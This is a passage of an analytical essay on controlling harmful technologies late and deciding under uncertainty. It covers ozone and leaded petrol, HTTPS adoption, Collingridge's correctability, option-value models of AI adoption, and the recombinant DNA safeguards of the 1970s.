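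The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, WMO (2026) reports, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. NOAA's scientists still expect recovery later this century, and they calculate that the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. To separate the effect of the treaty from that of the weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked for the pattern of recovery, by season and altitude, that falling chlorine should produce, and found it with 95 per cent confidence.

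The protocol has one serious gap, an exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's summary of their results, *Repair delayed* (2026), the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent escapes. They expect this to delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Their measure of recovery differs from the one behind the 2040 date. Governments postponed a decision on these chemicals in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

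### Web encryption

Browsers have been able to encrypt web traffic with HTTPS since 1995. For most of the next twenty years, banks and shops used it for payments, while most other sites left their pages readable to anyone who intercepted them. In 2010 a free program called Firesheep let people in a café take over the Facebook accounts of others on the same Wi-Fi. In 2015 attackers in China altered unencrypted pages on their way to readers, so that the readers' browsers flooded the software site GitHub with traffic without the readers knowing. Nobody has a reliable total for the harm done in those two decades.

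A site needs a certificate to prove its identity before a browser will trust the connection. Site owners usually had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service backed by Mozilla and others, opened to the public in December 2015 and made the process free and automatic. A program on the owner's server requests a certificate and receives a challenge, such as placing a particular file on the site. Let's Encrypt checks for the file and issues the certificate, which the program renews every few months.

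Google meanwhile pressed website owners to adopt encryption. In January 2017 its Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

Firefox loaded about 39 per cent of pages over HTTPS when Let's Encrypt opened, 67 per cent at the end of 2017 and 77 per cent a year later. By 2025 the figure was around 80 per cent worldwide and 95 per cent in the United States. Google reported that Chrome's figures rose from 30–45 per cent in 2015 to 95–99 per cent by 2020, and they have hardly moved since. The two browsers have different users, so their figures are not directly comparable.

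It is hard to say how much of this growth came from free certificates or warnings. Wikipedia and other large sites, which account for a lot of page views, switched at about the same time for their own reasons. Small sites probably needed both, because hobbyists who saw no problem would have had no interest in a free certificate without a warning, and it would have been unfair to warn those who could not afford a certificate.

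HTTPS also spread more easily than DNSSEC because browsers already supported it, so a site owner who turned it on immediately protected every visitor. But HTTPS does not protect visitors from a fraudulent site, since fraudsters can get free certificates too.

### The conditions for late control

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Unencrypted web traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a substitute? | Yes, from the 1920s, at a higher cost | Yes for spray cans; other uses took longer | Yes, from 1995, and free from 2015 |
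| Who had to change? | Refiners and carmakers | A few dozen producers, then the manufacturers they supplied | Millions of site owners |
| Could change proceed piecemeal? | Yes, by country and by car | Yes, by use and by country | Yes, by site |
| Did someone powerful gain? | Carmakers, which needed converters to work | Du Pont and other makers of substitutes | Google, because internet providers could no longer read or alter its pages |
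| Was the harm reversible? | Blood lead falls, but lost IQ does not return | Ozone recovers over decades, but people still get the extra cancers | New traffic is safe at once, but stolen secrets stay stolen |

The number of people who had to change seems to have mattered less than whether a few organisations could influence the rest. Millions of site owners switched to encryption partly because a handful of companies make the browsers that nearly everyone uses.

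In all three cases people also kept what they cared about. Drivers still had cars, households still had refrigerators, and websites looked the same. The harmful part of each technology was mostly separate from the entrenched part. When a substitute can fit the equipment and users a technology already has, controlling that technology late is much easier than its popularity suggests.

Regulation helped create these powerful allies. Carmakers needed unleaded petrol because Congress had passed strict limits on other pollutants, and Du Pont could expect to sell expensive substitutes only if governments restricted cheap CFCs. Regulators can sometimes create a group that profits from a change, which may be easier than defeating everyone who profits from the status quo.

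Whether the harm could be reversed affects how much these successes were worth, though it does not explain why any of the efforts succeeded. Governments completely ended the use of lead in road fuel, but doing so did not help the people whom lead had already harmed as children.

### Cases chosen for their success

These three cases are famous because they worked, so they cannot show how often late control works. They also cannot prove that the conditions in the table caused the successes, because failed efforts might have met the same conditions. A fairer test would list entrenched technologies that people knew to be harmful in, say, 1970, and count how many have since been fixed.

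Aviation fuel offers a small test of this kind. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded petrol, and in the United States they are the largest remaining source of lead in the air. Regulators know as much about this lead as about the lead from cars. But for decades nobody had an unleaded fuel that suited every engine, and these aircraft have no catalytic converters for lead to ruin. US regulators approved a widely usable substitute only in 2022, and they hope to end leaded aviation fuel by 2030. The comparison suggests that substitutes and powerful allies matter, but because aviation lacked both, it cannot show how much each one matters.

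Climate change is a much larger failure. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. UNFCCC's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026), a negotiating document from that year's UN climate talks, puts expected warming at about 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their plans. Some projections before the 2015 Paris Agreement exceeded 4 °C, so the effort has had some effect, but the agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2 °C.

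On the same five points, fossil fuels compare badly with CFCs. Good substitutes for coal power and petrol cars became cheap only recently, and those for steel, cement and long flights are still expensive. Almost every business and household has to change something. They can change piecemeal, but each country pays for its own cuts while everyone shares the benefit. Makers of solar panels and batteries gain, but oil companies stand to lose their main product. Du Pont risked 2 per cent of its revenue. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The ozone treaty has also done a lot for the climate, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. IISD (2025) cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1 °C of warming by 2050.

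The rules for making decisions differ too. Climate negotiators work by consensus, so a few governments can block a text that most others want. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes how they failed to agree on a proposed pact in Antalya in November 2026. The European Union now plans to propose changes to the consensus rule, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026). Voting might help less with climate change than it could with CFCs, though, because a country that depends on oil would have much more reason to leave a treaty after losing a vote.

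## Choosing under ignorance: correctable decisions and the value of waiting

Governments could keep tightening the ozone treaty because they had designed it to be easy to revise. Collingridge recommended a similar approach to decisions about technology. Nobody can reliably predict a new technology's harms, so he advised planners to assume they will make mistakes and to prefer choices they can easily correct.

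Collingridge took this view from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory true but can make progress by finding where it is wrong. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge contrasted his approach with the "justificationist" view that a decision is rational only if it can be fully justified in advance. Planners who hold that view have a strong reason to play down their doubts.

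A decision is highly corrigible, in Collingridge's sense, if people can discover that it was a mistake and then remove the damage, both quickly and cheaply. To discover mistakes, they have to keep monitoring a technology after approving it. Croy quotes Collingridge's definition of monitoring as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error".

### Two large power stations or two hundred small ones

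Collingridge contrasts a few large power stations with many small ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country needs 2,000 megawatts of new capacity. It can order two large stations at £2 billion each, which take ten years to build, or two hundred small ones at £25 million each, which take a year. The small stations cost £5 billion in total, £1 billion more than the large ones, because they lose the economies of scale.

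Now suppose the chosen design has a defect that makes every station useless. Engineers discover it in the large stations only when both are finished, and replacing them costs another £4 billion. With small stations, they discover it after building the first ten, and replacing those costs £250 million. Collingridge's main terms all describe differences between these two programmes:

- **Control cost**, the price of remedying the mistake, is £4 billion for the large stations and £250 million for the small ones.
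- **Flexibility** means keeping options open. After ten small stations, the planners can still order another design or pay for home insulation instead. After ordering two large ones, they have little left to decide.
- **Controllability** is how effectively, cheaply and quickly people can steer the whole course of a technology, as well as correct particular errors. A government that wanted to move from coal to gas could do so a few small stations at a time.
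- **Insensitivity to error** means that a mistake makes little difference to the final result, because people can fix it soon and the wrong decision costs hardly more than the right one. If demand turns out 5 per cent below the forecast, the planners can stop ten small stations early. They cannot build nine-tenths of a large one.

Collingridge regarded making correctable decisions, choosing controllable systems and keeping options open as equivalent ways of deciding under ignorance. He advised planners who don't know the control cost in advance to choose the option with the lowest fixed costs, since they would lose less by abandoning it.

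Small units are not enough by themselves, as engineers have found with the internet. If the country ordered all two hundred stations on the same day, it would find the defect too late to save any of them. The planners benefit mainly from building in stages and checking the results of each stage before starting the next.

Nuclear power is a hard case for Collingridge's approach. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, finds that it has all the technical features Collingridge blamed for inflexibility, including high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. The industry also tends to centralise decisions and concentrate its experts in a few organisations, which can form a strong coalition against change.

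### How much correctability to buy

Whether the small stations are worth an extra £1 billion depends on how likely the defect is. If its probability is *p*, the expected cost in billions of pounds is 4 + 4*p* for the large stations and 5 + 0.25*p* for the small ones. The small stations are cheaper on average if *p* is more than about 27 per cent.

Collingridge recommended correctable decisions because nobody can predict a technology's harms. Croy's main objection is that without some prediction, planners can't tell how much correctability is worthwhile. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, let alone the harm from not monitoring it. Mistakes are inevitable, but they may be rare or trivial. People may also have good reason to accept a less flexible approach when a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS.

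Croy also doubts that "keep your options open" means much. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is always practically infinite. People want more good options, but they need some foresight to tell which ones are good.

In a 1982 book, Collingridge argued that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. He was right that an engineer can see that a power station takes ten years to build without predicting its harms. But an engineer who knows how much flexibility the country would get still doesn't know whether it is worth £1 billion.

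Croy's own, more modest rule is that developers should always pursue some correctable options and should favour variety most when they know least. In the example, one large station and a hundred small ones would cost £4.5 billion and would be a reasonable compromise for planners who had no idea whether *p* was 5 or 50 per cent.

### The value of waiting

A few years before Collingridge's book, economists had begun to calculate the value of flexibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development of the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. The authorities can leave a forest standing this year and still build the road next year, but they cannot get the forest back once they build the road.

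Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists often call this "quasi-option value" because they had already used "option value" for something else. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in the first period and, if it is harmless, another 10 in the second. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is harmful, in which case using it in the second period causes a loss of 40, regardless of when people adopted it.

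| Choice | Sum | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, irrevocably | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 | 5 |
| Wait while research reveals the truth, then adopt only if harmless | 0 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
| Adopt now, then withdraw at a cost of 5 if harmful | 10 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 | 15.5 |

Waiting is better than irrevocable adoption, even though it sacrifices a guaranteed benefit of 10. But adopting with the ability to withdraw is much better than either, as long as people learn of the harm before the second period begins. If withdrawing means a loss of *k*, adopting this way is worth 17 − 0.3*k*, so waiting is better only if *k* exceeds 33.3. People therefore have much less reason to wait when they can abandon a technology with little loss.

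A planner who forgot that research would bring new information would wrongly adopt immediately. On the odds known today, adopting in the second period would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the planner would expect never to adopt after waiting. Waiting would therefore seem to be worth 0, less than the 5 from adopting now. Its true value is 7, and the 7 that the planner overlooked is Arrow and Fisher's option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a kind of tax that the planner should subtract from the value of adopting now. This gives 5 − 7 = −2. Because this is negative, the planner correctly waits.

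Fisher (1997) argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this is the same quantity as the value of being able to postpone a business investment. The two differ in the example, where being able to postpone raises the best available result from 5 to 7 and so is worth at most 2.

An irreversible choice can still be the right one. If the harm were 20 instead of 40, irrevocable adoption would be worth 10 + 7 − 6 = 11, and people should go ahead. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that, in more complicated models, the chance to learn favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

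Lawyers have adopted a similar idea. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", under which people give up some benefit to preserve the status quo while new information arrives. In the example, waiting means giving up 10 in the first period. The loss would be larger if the status quo were itself harmful. If going without the technology caused a further loss of 8 in the first period, perhaps because patients went untreated, waiting would be worth 7 − 8 = −1, and irrevocable adoption would be better.

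### When only use reveals the harm

So far we have assumed that research reveals the truth while people wait. If they can learn about the harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting. Adopting in the second period would be worth −5, so they never adopt and waiting is worth 0. Even irrevocable adoption, which is worth 5, is better.

Other economists made this point against Arrow and Fisher in 1984. Fisher and Hanemann accepted it but thought such cases were less common than their critics implied. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting it down. Most of the arguments about option value were over environmental questions like the one about the forest.

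They also asked how much use is needed to get the information. Suppose 5 per cent of people adopt the technology irrevocably, and their experience shows whether it is harmful. They gain 0.5 in the first period. If the technology is harmless, everyone else then adopts it, and if it is harmful, the early users lose 2. The trial is worth 0.5 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, nearly as much as waiting for free research.

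But if a 5 per cent trial has only a 5 per cent chance of exposing the harm, a clean result reduces the probability of harm only from 30 to 29 per cent. Nobody else should join after that result, and the trial is worth just 0.25. The case for small trials therefore depends on whether the harm would show up on a small scale, as a toxic ingredient probably would and smog from a few hundred cars would not.

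### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) built a mathematical model to find out whether slowing down such a promising technology could ever make sense.

The model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be the kind that leads to a disaster. If a disaster comes, each sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, since a more powerful tool can do more harm when people misuse it. Each year without a disaster makes everyone a little more confident that none is coming.

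A sector should switch when

*N* − *O* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × [*O* ÷ (*r* − *g*) + (*D* − *N*) ÷ (*r* − *G*)]

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster. The left side is the extra output from switching this year. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back.

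The term in square brackets is the loss to a stuck sector, which has given up the old technology's output forever and suffers damage that exceeds what the new technology still produces. Dividing by *r* − *g* or *r* − *G* converts a growing yearly amount into its value today. Here *r* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *g* and *G* are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

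Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent, each unit of initial net damage counts as 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 units today. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, each unit counts as 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038), or 500. Getting stuck with the faster-growing technology is therefore about seven times as bad for the same initial damage. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so people lose relatively little by waiting a few more years.

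In their example, the old technology grows at 2 per cent, the initial probability of disaster is 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years for the slower technology and almost 60 for the faster one.

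Adoption of the faster technology should still start sooner. With these numbers, the condition implies that the sectors with the least potential damage should switch after about 9 years if the technology is fast and about 18 if it is slow. Faster growth delays adoption mainly in sectors where a disaster would do the most damage. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one has fallen from 20 to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

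Private firms would switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler rule would let low-risk sectors adopt freely and ban the technology in high-risk sectors until a set date.

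The decades-long delays depend on weakly supported numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, about 10 per cent, to include lesser disasters. They also left out any choice about how people use the technology, and acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulators could prevent misuse. Most importantly, people in their model learn at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology.

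### Learning by use

Gans challenged that last assumption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) describes a two-period model in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so people learn nothing if no one adopts it. Unlike in the earlier example, a harmful technology also does damage in the first period.

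Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period, and a harmful version also does damage of 50, for a net loss of 40 as before. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, the expected value of full adoption in the first period is 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5. If people can withdraw freely, the expected value of the second period is 0.7 × 10 = 7, because they keep the technology only if it proves harmless. The total is 2, so they should adopt the technology even though they expect it to do more harm than good at first.

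More generally, full adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below

(1 + *δ*) × *b* ÷ (*d* + *δ* × *b*)

where *b* is the benefit, *d* is the damage and *δ* is how much people value the second period compared with the first. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the model give a plus.) If people value both periods equally, the limit in this example is 20 ÷ 60, or one in three. If they could learn nothing, it would be only one in five.

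The case for adoption is weaker when people cannot withdraw, because early adopters are stuck with any harm. The best share to adopt in the first period is then often above zero but below 100%. This table gives that share for the same benefit and damage, with both periods valued equally and research that always finds the truth.

| Chance of harm | Learn by use, can withdraw | Learn by use, cannot withdraw | Learn by research, can withdraw | Learn by research, cannot withdraw |
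|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 15% | All | 71% | All | None |
| 22% | All | 44% | None | None |
| 30% | All | None | None | None |
| 40% | None | None | None | None |

If nobody could learn anything, people would adopt fully below 20 per cent and not at all above it. Learning by use can therefore either lower or raise adoption when adoption is irreversible. At 15 per cent it makes optimists more cautious, and at 22 per cent it leads mild pessimists to try the technology in part of the economy. Research while waiting never increases first-period adoption.

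Gans thinks research works well where the laboratory resembles the outside world, as it does for drugs and building materials. It is less reliable when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it. Generative AI may discourage some students while giving others a personal tutor, and a laboratory study could miss the longer-term effects.

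The cases in earlier sections support each side in part. Toxicologists injected long nanotubes into mice and learned that the tubes behave like asbestos, without waiting for workers to fall ill. But Haagen-Smit worked out the chemistry of smog only after millions of people had bought cars. Leaded petrol is a difficult case for Gans's argument, because drivers burned it for about forty years while researchers paid by the industry reported no danger. People learn from use only if somebody looks for the harm and is free to report it, which is why Collingridge emphasized monitoring so much.

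Gans also recommends keeping several AI designs under development, even if one dominates the market. Otherwise regulators may discover a harm in the dominant design and have no good alternative. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open, and it is useful whether people learn by research or by use.

### Harms that allow no second trial

Trial and error works only if the first error is survivable. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10, but its first use has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 5,000. The expected loss is 50. Being able to withdraw the technology afterwards is worth nothing, so any useful learning has to happen before the first use.

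Gans's model does not cover catastrophes well. Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and attributes most fears of catastrophe to a future, more general AI. It is reasonable to assume that people can notice and respond to harms with precedents, but if faster adoption led to a catastrophe, they would learn of the danger only as most of the damage happened.

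People can sometimes turn one large gamble into several small ones. Bergen reproduces van de Poel's sixteen conditions for experimenting responsibly with technology in society. They include containing the risks as far as reasonably possible, scaling up deliberately to avoid large-scale harm, and ensuring that any harm can be reversed or its victims compensated. These conditions are sensible, but scaling up slowly helps only if small failures give warning of large ones, and a danger that appears suddenly above some threshold may cause no small failures first.

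Bergen also distinguishes being able to stop developing and using a technology from being able to undo what it has already done. A government can close its nuclear power stations, for example, but it still has to look after their waste. In the worked example, the withdrawal cost of 5 has to cover both stopping the technology and undoing its effects, and a planner who counts only the cost of stopping will adopt too readily.

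Collingridge later advised people to avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Genus and Stirling note that this fits poorly with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for fast and sweeping action. They reply that many small changes can add up to a radical one, but admit that the tension remains. A country that moves slowly to keep its energy options open continues to add carbon dioxide to the air that it cannot easily remove.

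### Deciding without probabilities

The option-value models all require a probability of harm, which people choosing under ignorance don't have. Collingridge rejected such calculations for this reason. But the worked example suggests that the probability can sometimes matter much less when a decision is correctable, which also weakens Croy's objection.

Let the probability of harm be *p*. Irrevocable adoption is worth 20 − 50*p* and waiting for research is worth 10 − 10*p*, so adoption is better only if *p* is below 25 per cent. Planners who do not know whether *p* is 10 or 40 per cent cannot make this choice with confidence.

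If the planners can withdraw at a cost of *k*, adoption is worth 20 − 10*p* − *kp*, which is better than waiting whenever *kp* is less than 10. If *k* is 5, adoption is better even if harm is certain, because one period's benefit exceeds the cost of withdrawal, so the planners don't need to know the probability of harm. If *k* is 20, they need to know only whether *p* is below 50 per cent, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

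Decision makers still need to know that they would notice the harm in time. Acemoglu and Lensman treat every year without a disaster as evidence of safety because their model assumes that a disaster is equally likely every year. But with a disease that is slow to appear, such as mesothelioma, the first ten years without harm would be almost no evidence of safety.

They also need to know how hard the technology would be to withdraw, and they may not know that either. Manufacturers stopped using CFCs in spray cans with little trouble, but the gases already released will go on destroying ozone for decades.

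Planners can partly assess how hard a technology's harms would be to correct, even if they can't predict what those harms will be. They can ask whether the technology leaves behind anything that persists, spreads or copies itself after people stop using it. Chemists knew from the start that CFCs were unusually stable, so they could have suspected that the gases would stay in the air for a long time, before anyone knew why that would matter.

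## Adjustable safeguards: recombinant DNA after 1973

In the early 1970s biologists learned to give bacteria genes from unrelated species. Unlike CFCs, which last for decades in the air but don't multiply, a bacterium that escaped from a laboratory might go on copying those genes indefinitely. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist whose work started the argument, later compared altering microbes to altering the climate, telling Grace that "you can't make a local change."

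A harmful escape might therefore be impossible to correct, and nobody could say how likely one was. Biologists responded with strict rules that they expected to loosen as they learned more, and with bacteria designed to die outside the laboratory.

### How to move a gene

DNA stores hereditary information in a sequence of four chemical units, known by the letters A, C, G and T. In the method that spread after 1973, a researcher moves a gene from one species to another in three steps:

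1. An enzyme cuts the DNA. The enzyme EcoRI, for example, cuts wherever it meets the sequence GAATTC and leaves the letters AATT hanging loose at each end. Because A pairs with T, any two pieces with these ends stick together, even if one comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium.
2. The researcher uses the same enzyme to open some plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry, and mixes them with the pieces. A second enzyme seals the joins.
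3. The researcher puts the plasmids into a host cell, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA too. If it divides every half hour, one bacterium becomes about a million in ten hours.

Berg's laboratory had used a more laborious method to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, heard about the work from Berg's student Janet Mertz and phoned Berg in alarm. *E. coli* lives in the human intestine, so a laboratory strain carrying tumour genes might infect people. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that Berg had not planned to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria, but his own recollection, which Grace quotes, suggests he had. Berg talked to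 colleagues and dropped the experiment.

Millions of people received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccines in the 1950s without any apparent harm, as Singer (1977) points out in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. But nobody had experience of SV40 genes inside a bacterium that might settle in the gut.

When few laboratories could do the work, a cautious one could deal with the problem by stopping. That changed in 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used the cutting enzymes to put new genes into *E. coli*. Berg told Grace that the work became simple enough for a high school. Other scientists soon wrote to ask for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the tumour virus experiment Berg had given up, and that he recalled being "really shocked".

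People also worried that *E. coli* might acquire the gene for botulinum toxin, or pass antibiotic resistance to bacteria that cause disease. One biologist suggested that gut bacteria able to digest cellulose would deprive people of dietary fibre and so cause bowel disease. In each case scientists could name the harm but could not estimate its probability. They were closer to ignorance in the "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher chopped up an animal's entire DNA and put random pieces into bacteria without knowing which genes the pieces contained.

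### From a letter to a set of rules

Boyer described the method in June 1973 at a conference in New Hampshire. Participants discussed the hazards that evening and voted the next morning to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. The conference's chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the Academy. They warned of new kinds of viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked for a committee that could recommend guidelines if necessary.

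The academy asked Berg to lead the committee. In July 1974 the committee published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee admitted it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting.

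Nobody had the power to enforce this moratorium, but as far as anyone knows every laboratory observed it. The request was narrow and temporary, which helped. Grace notes that the committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

About 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. By most accounts the meeting was bad-tempered. On the last evening the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what could happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt someone, and Berg remembered that several colleagues "blanched". The organisers presented their recommendations the next morning. They had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose, but participants demanded one, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the recommendations.

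The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), said that most of the research should go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. It divided experiments into four levels of risk and listed some that nobody should yet attempt. The standards were to be stricter at first and change as methods improved and risk estimates changed.

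The new NIH committee turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which took effect on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how other federal agencies agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Britain wrote its own guidelines, broadly similar to the NIH's, but banned no experiments outright.

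### Matching the barriers to the risk

The guidelines required two kinds of barrier for every experiment with *E. coli*. Physical containment keeps the organisms in the laboratory. It had four levels:

- **P1** was ordinary good practice in microbiology.
- **P2** added precautions such as keeping bacteria out of the air.
- **P3** required lower air pressure in the laboratory than in the rest of the building, so that air would flow in and not out.
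- **P4** required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out, as for the most dangerous known diseases.

Biological containment means using hosts and plasmids that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which rarely settles in a healthy human bowel. At EK2, no more than one in 100 million could survive outside special laboratory conditions. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm this in animals. Nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977.

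For shotgun experiments, the required barriers depended mainly on where the DNA came from.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Experiments with primate DNA required the strongest barriers because the DNA might contain hidden viruses that could infect people, or genes that would work in the human body. The weakest barriers were enough for DNA from bacteria that already exchanged genes with *E. coli*, since those combinations had probably already occurred in nature.

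Even before anyone revised the guidelines, a laboratory could also qualify for lighter precautions in its own experiment by finding out more about the DNA it was using. A researcher who purified a bird gene to 99 per cent and showed that the sample carried no harmful genes could drop one level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. After isolating a single line of bacteria and showing that it was harmless, a researcher could use P2 or even P1.

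Six kinds of experiment remained prohibited, including work with DNA from the most dangerous germs, the deliberate transfer of genes for powerful toxins, and any release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

### How weak were the weakened bacteria?

The first EK2 host was a strain of K-12 named χ1776 for the bicentennial of American independence. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, a member of the NIH committee, made it. He disabled the strain's ability to make diaminopimelic acid, which *E. coli* needs for its cell wall and would seldom find in the gut. Some of the early mutants survived without it by producing a sticky coating, so he had to add another mutation to stop them. The final strain also needed a supply of one component of DNA, and bile killed it.

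Singer reports that the committee had in mind accidents involving a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If a worker swallowed a thousand bacteria that met the EK2 standard, the chance of any surviving would be about one in 100,000. But ten litres of dense culture can hold ten trillion bacteria, and at the same rate 100,000 would survive. The weakened strains therefore protected much better against a splash than against a vat poured down the drain, so physical containment still mattered.

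Grace found that the strains were also less crippled than scientists had believed. Curtiss's trouble with the early mutants suggests why it is hard to cripple a strain reliably. A designer has to block every route by which billions of rapidly dividing cells might survive, and a laboratory test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try. The mistake had no known consequences because the foreign genes were harmless, but with a dangerous organism, people would have been relying on a weaker barrier than the one they had approved.

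χ1776 had a more ordinary drawback, too. It was difficult to grow, so researchers had a strong interest in evidence that they could safely use something else.

### Testing the fears

Some of the evidence came from volunteers who swallowed K-12. In experiments that E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith published separately in 1975, the bacteria passed through the volunteers and disappeared within about a week. In June 1977 specialists in intestinal infection met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that foreign DNA would not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. To cause one, a bacterium has to settle in the gut, withstand the body's defences, make people ill and spread to others. This takes many genes working together, and K-12 lacks most of them.

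These findings did not rule out the danger feared from Berg's cancelled experiment, that a harmless bacterium might deliver a tumour virus. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH led a test of this with polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents. It suited the test because it does not appear to infect humans, and because mice catch it from tiny doses and then produce antibodies, which let the researchers detect even a slight infection.

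Martin, Rowe and their colleagues put the virus's complete DNA into plasmids in χ1776, working under maximum containment. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then tested the mice's blood for antibodies. They found no infection in mice given bacteria that carried a single copy of the virus's DNA. The purified plasmid DNA was not infectious either, unless the researchers first cut the viral DNA out of the plasmid.

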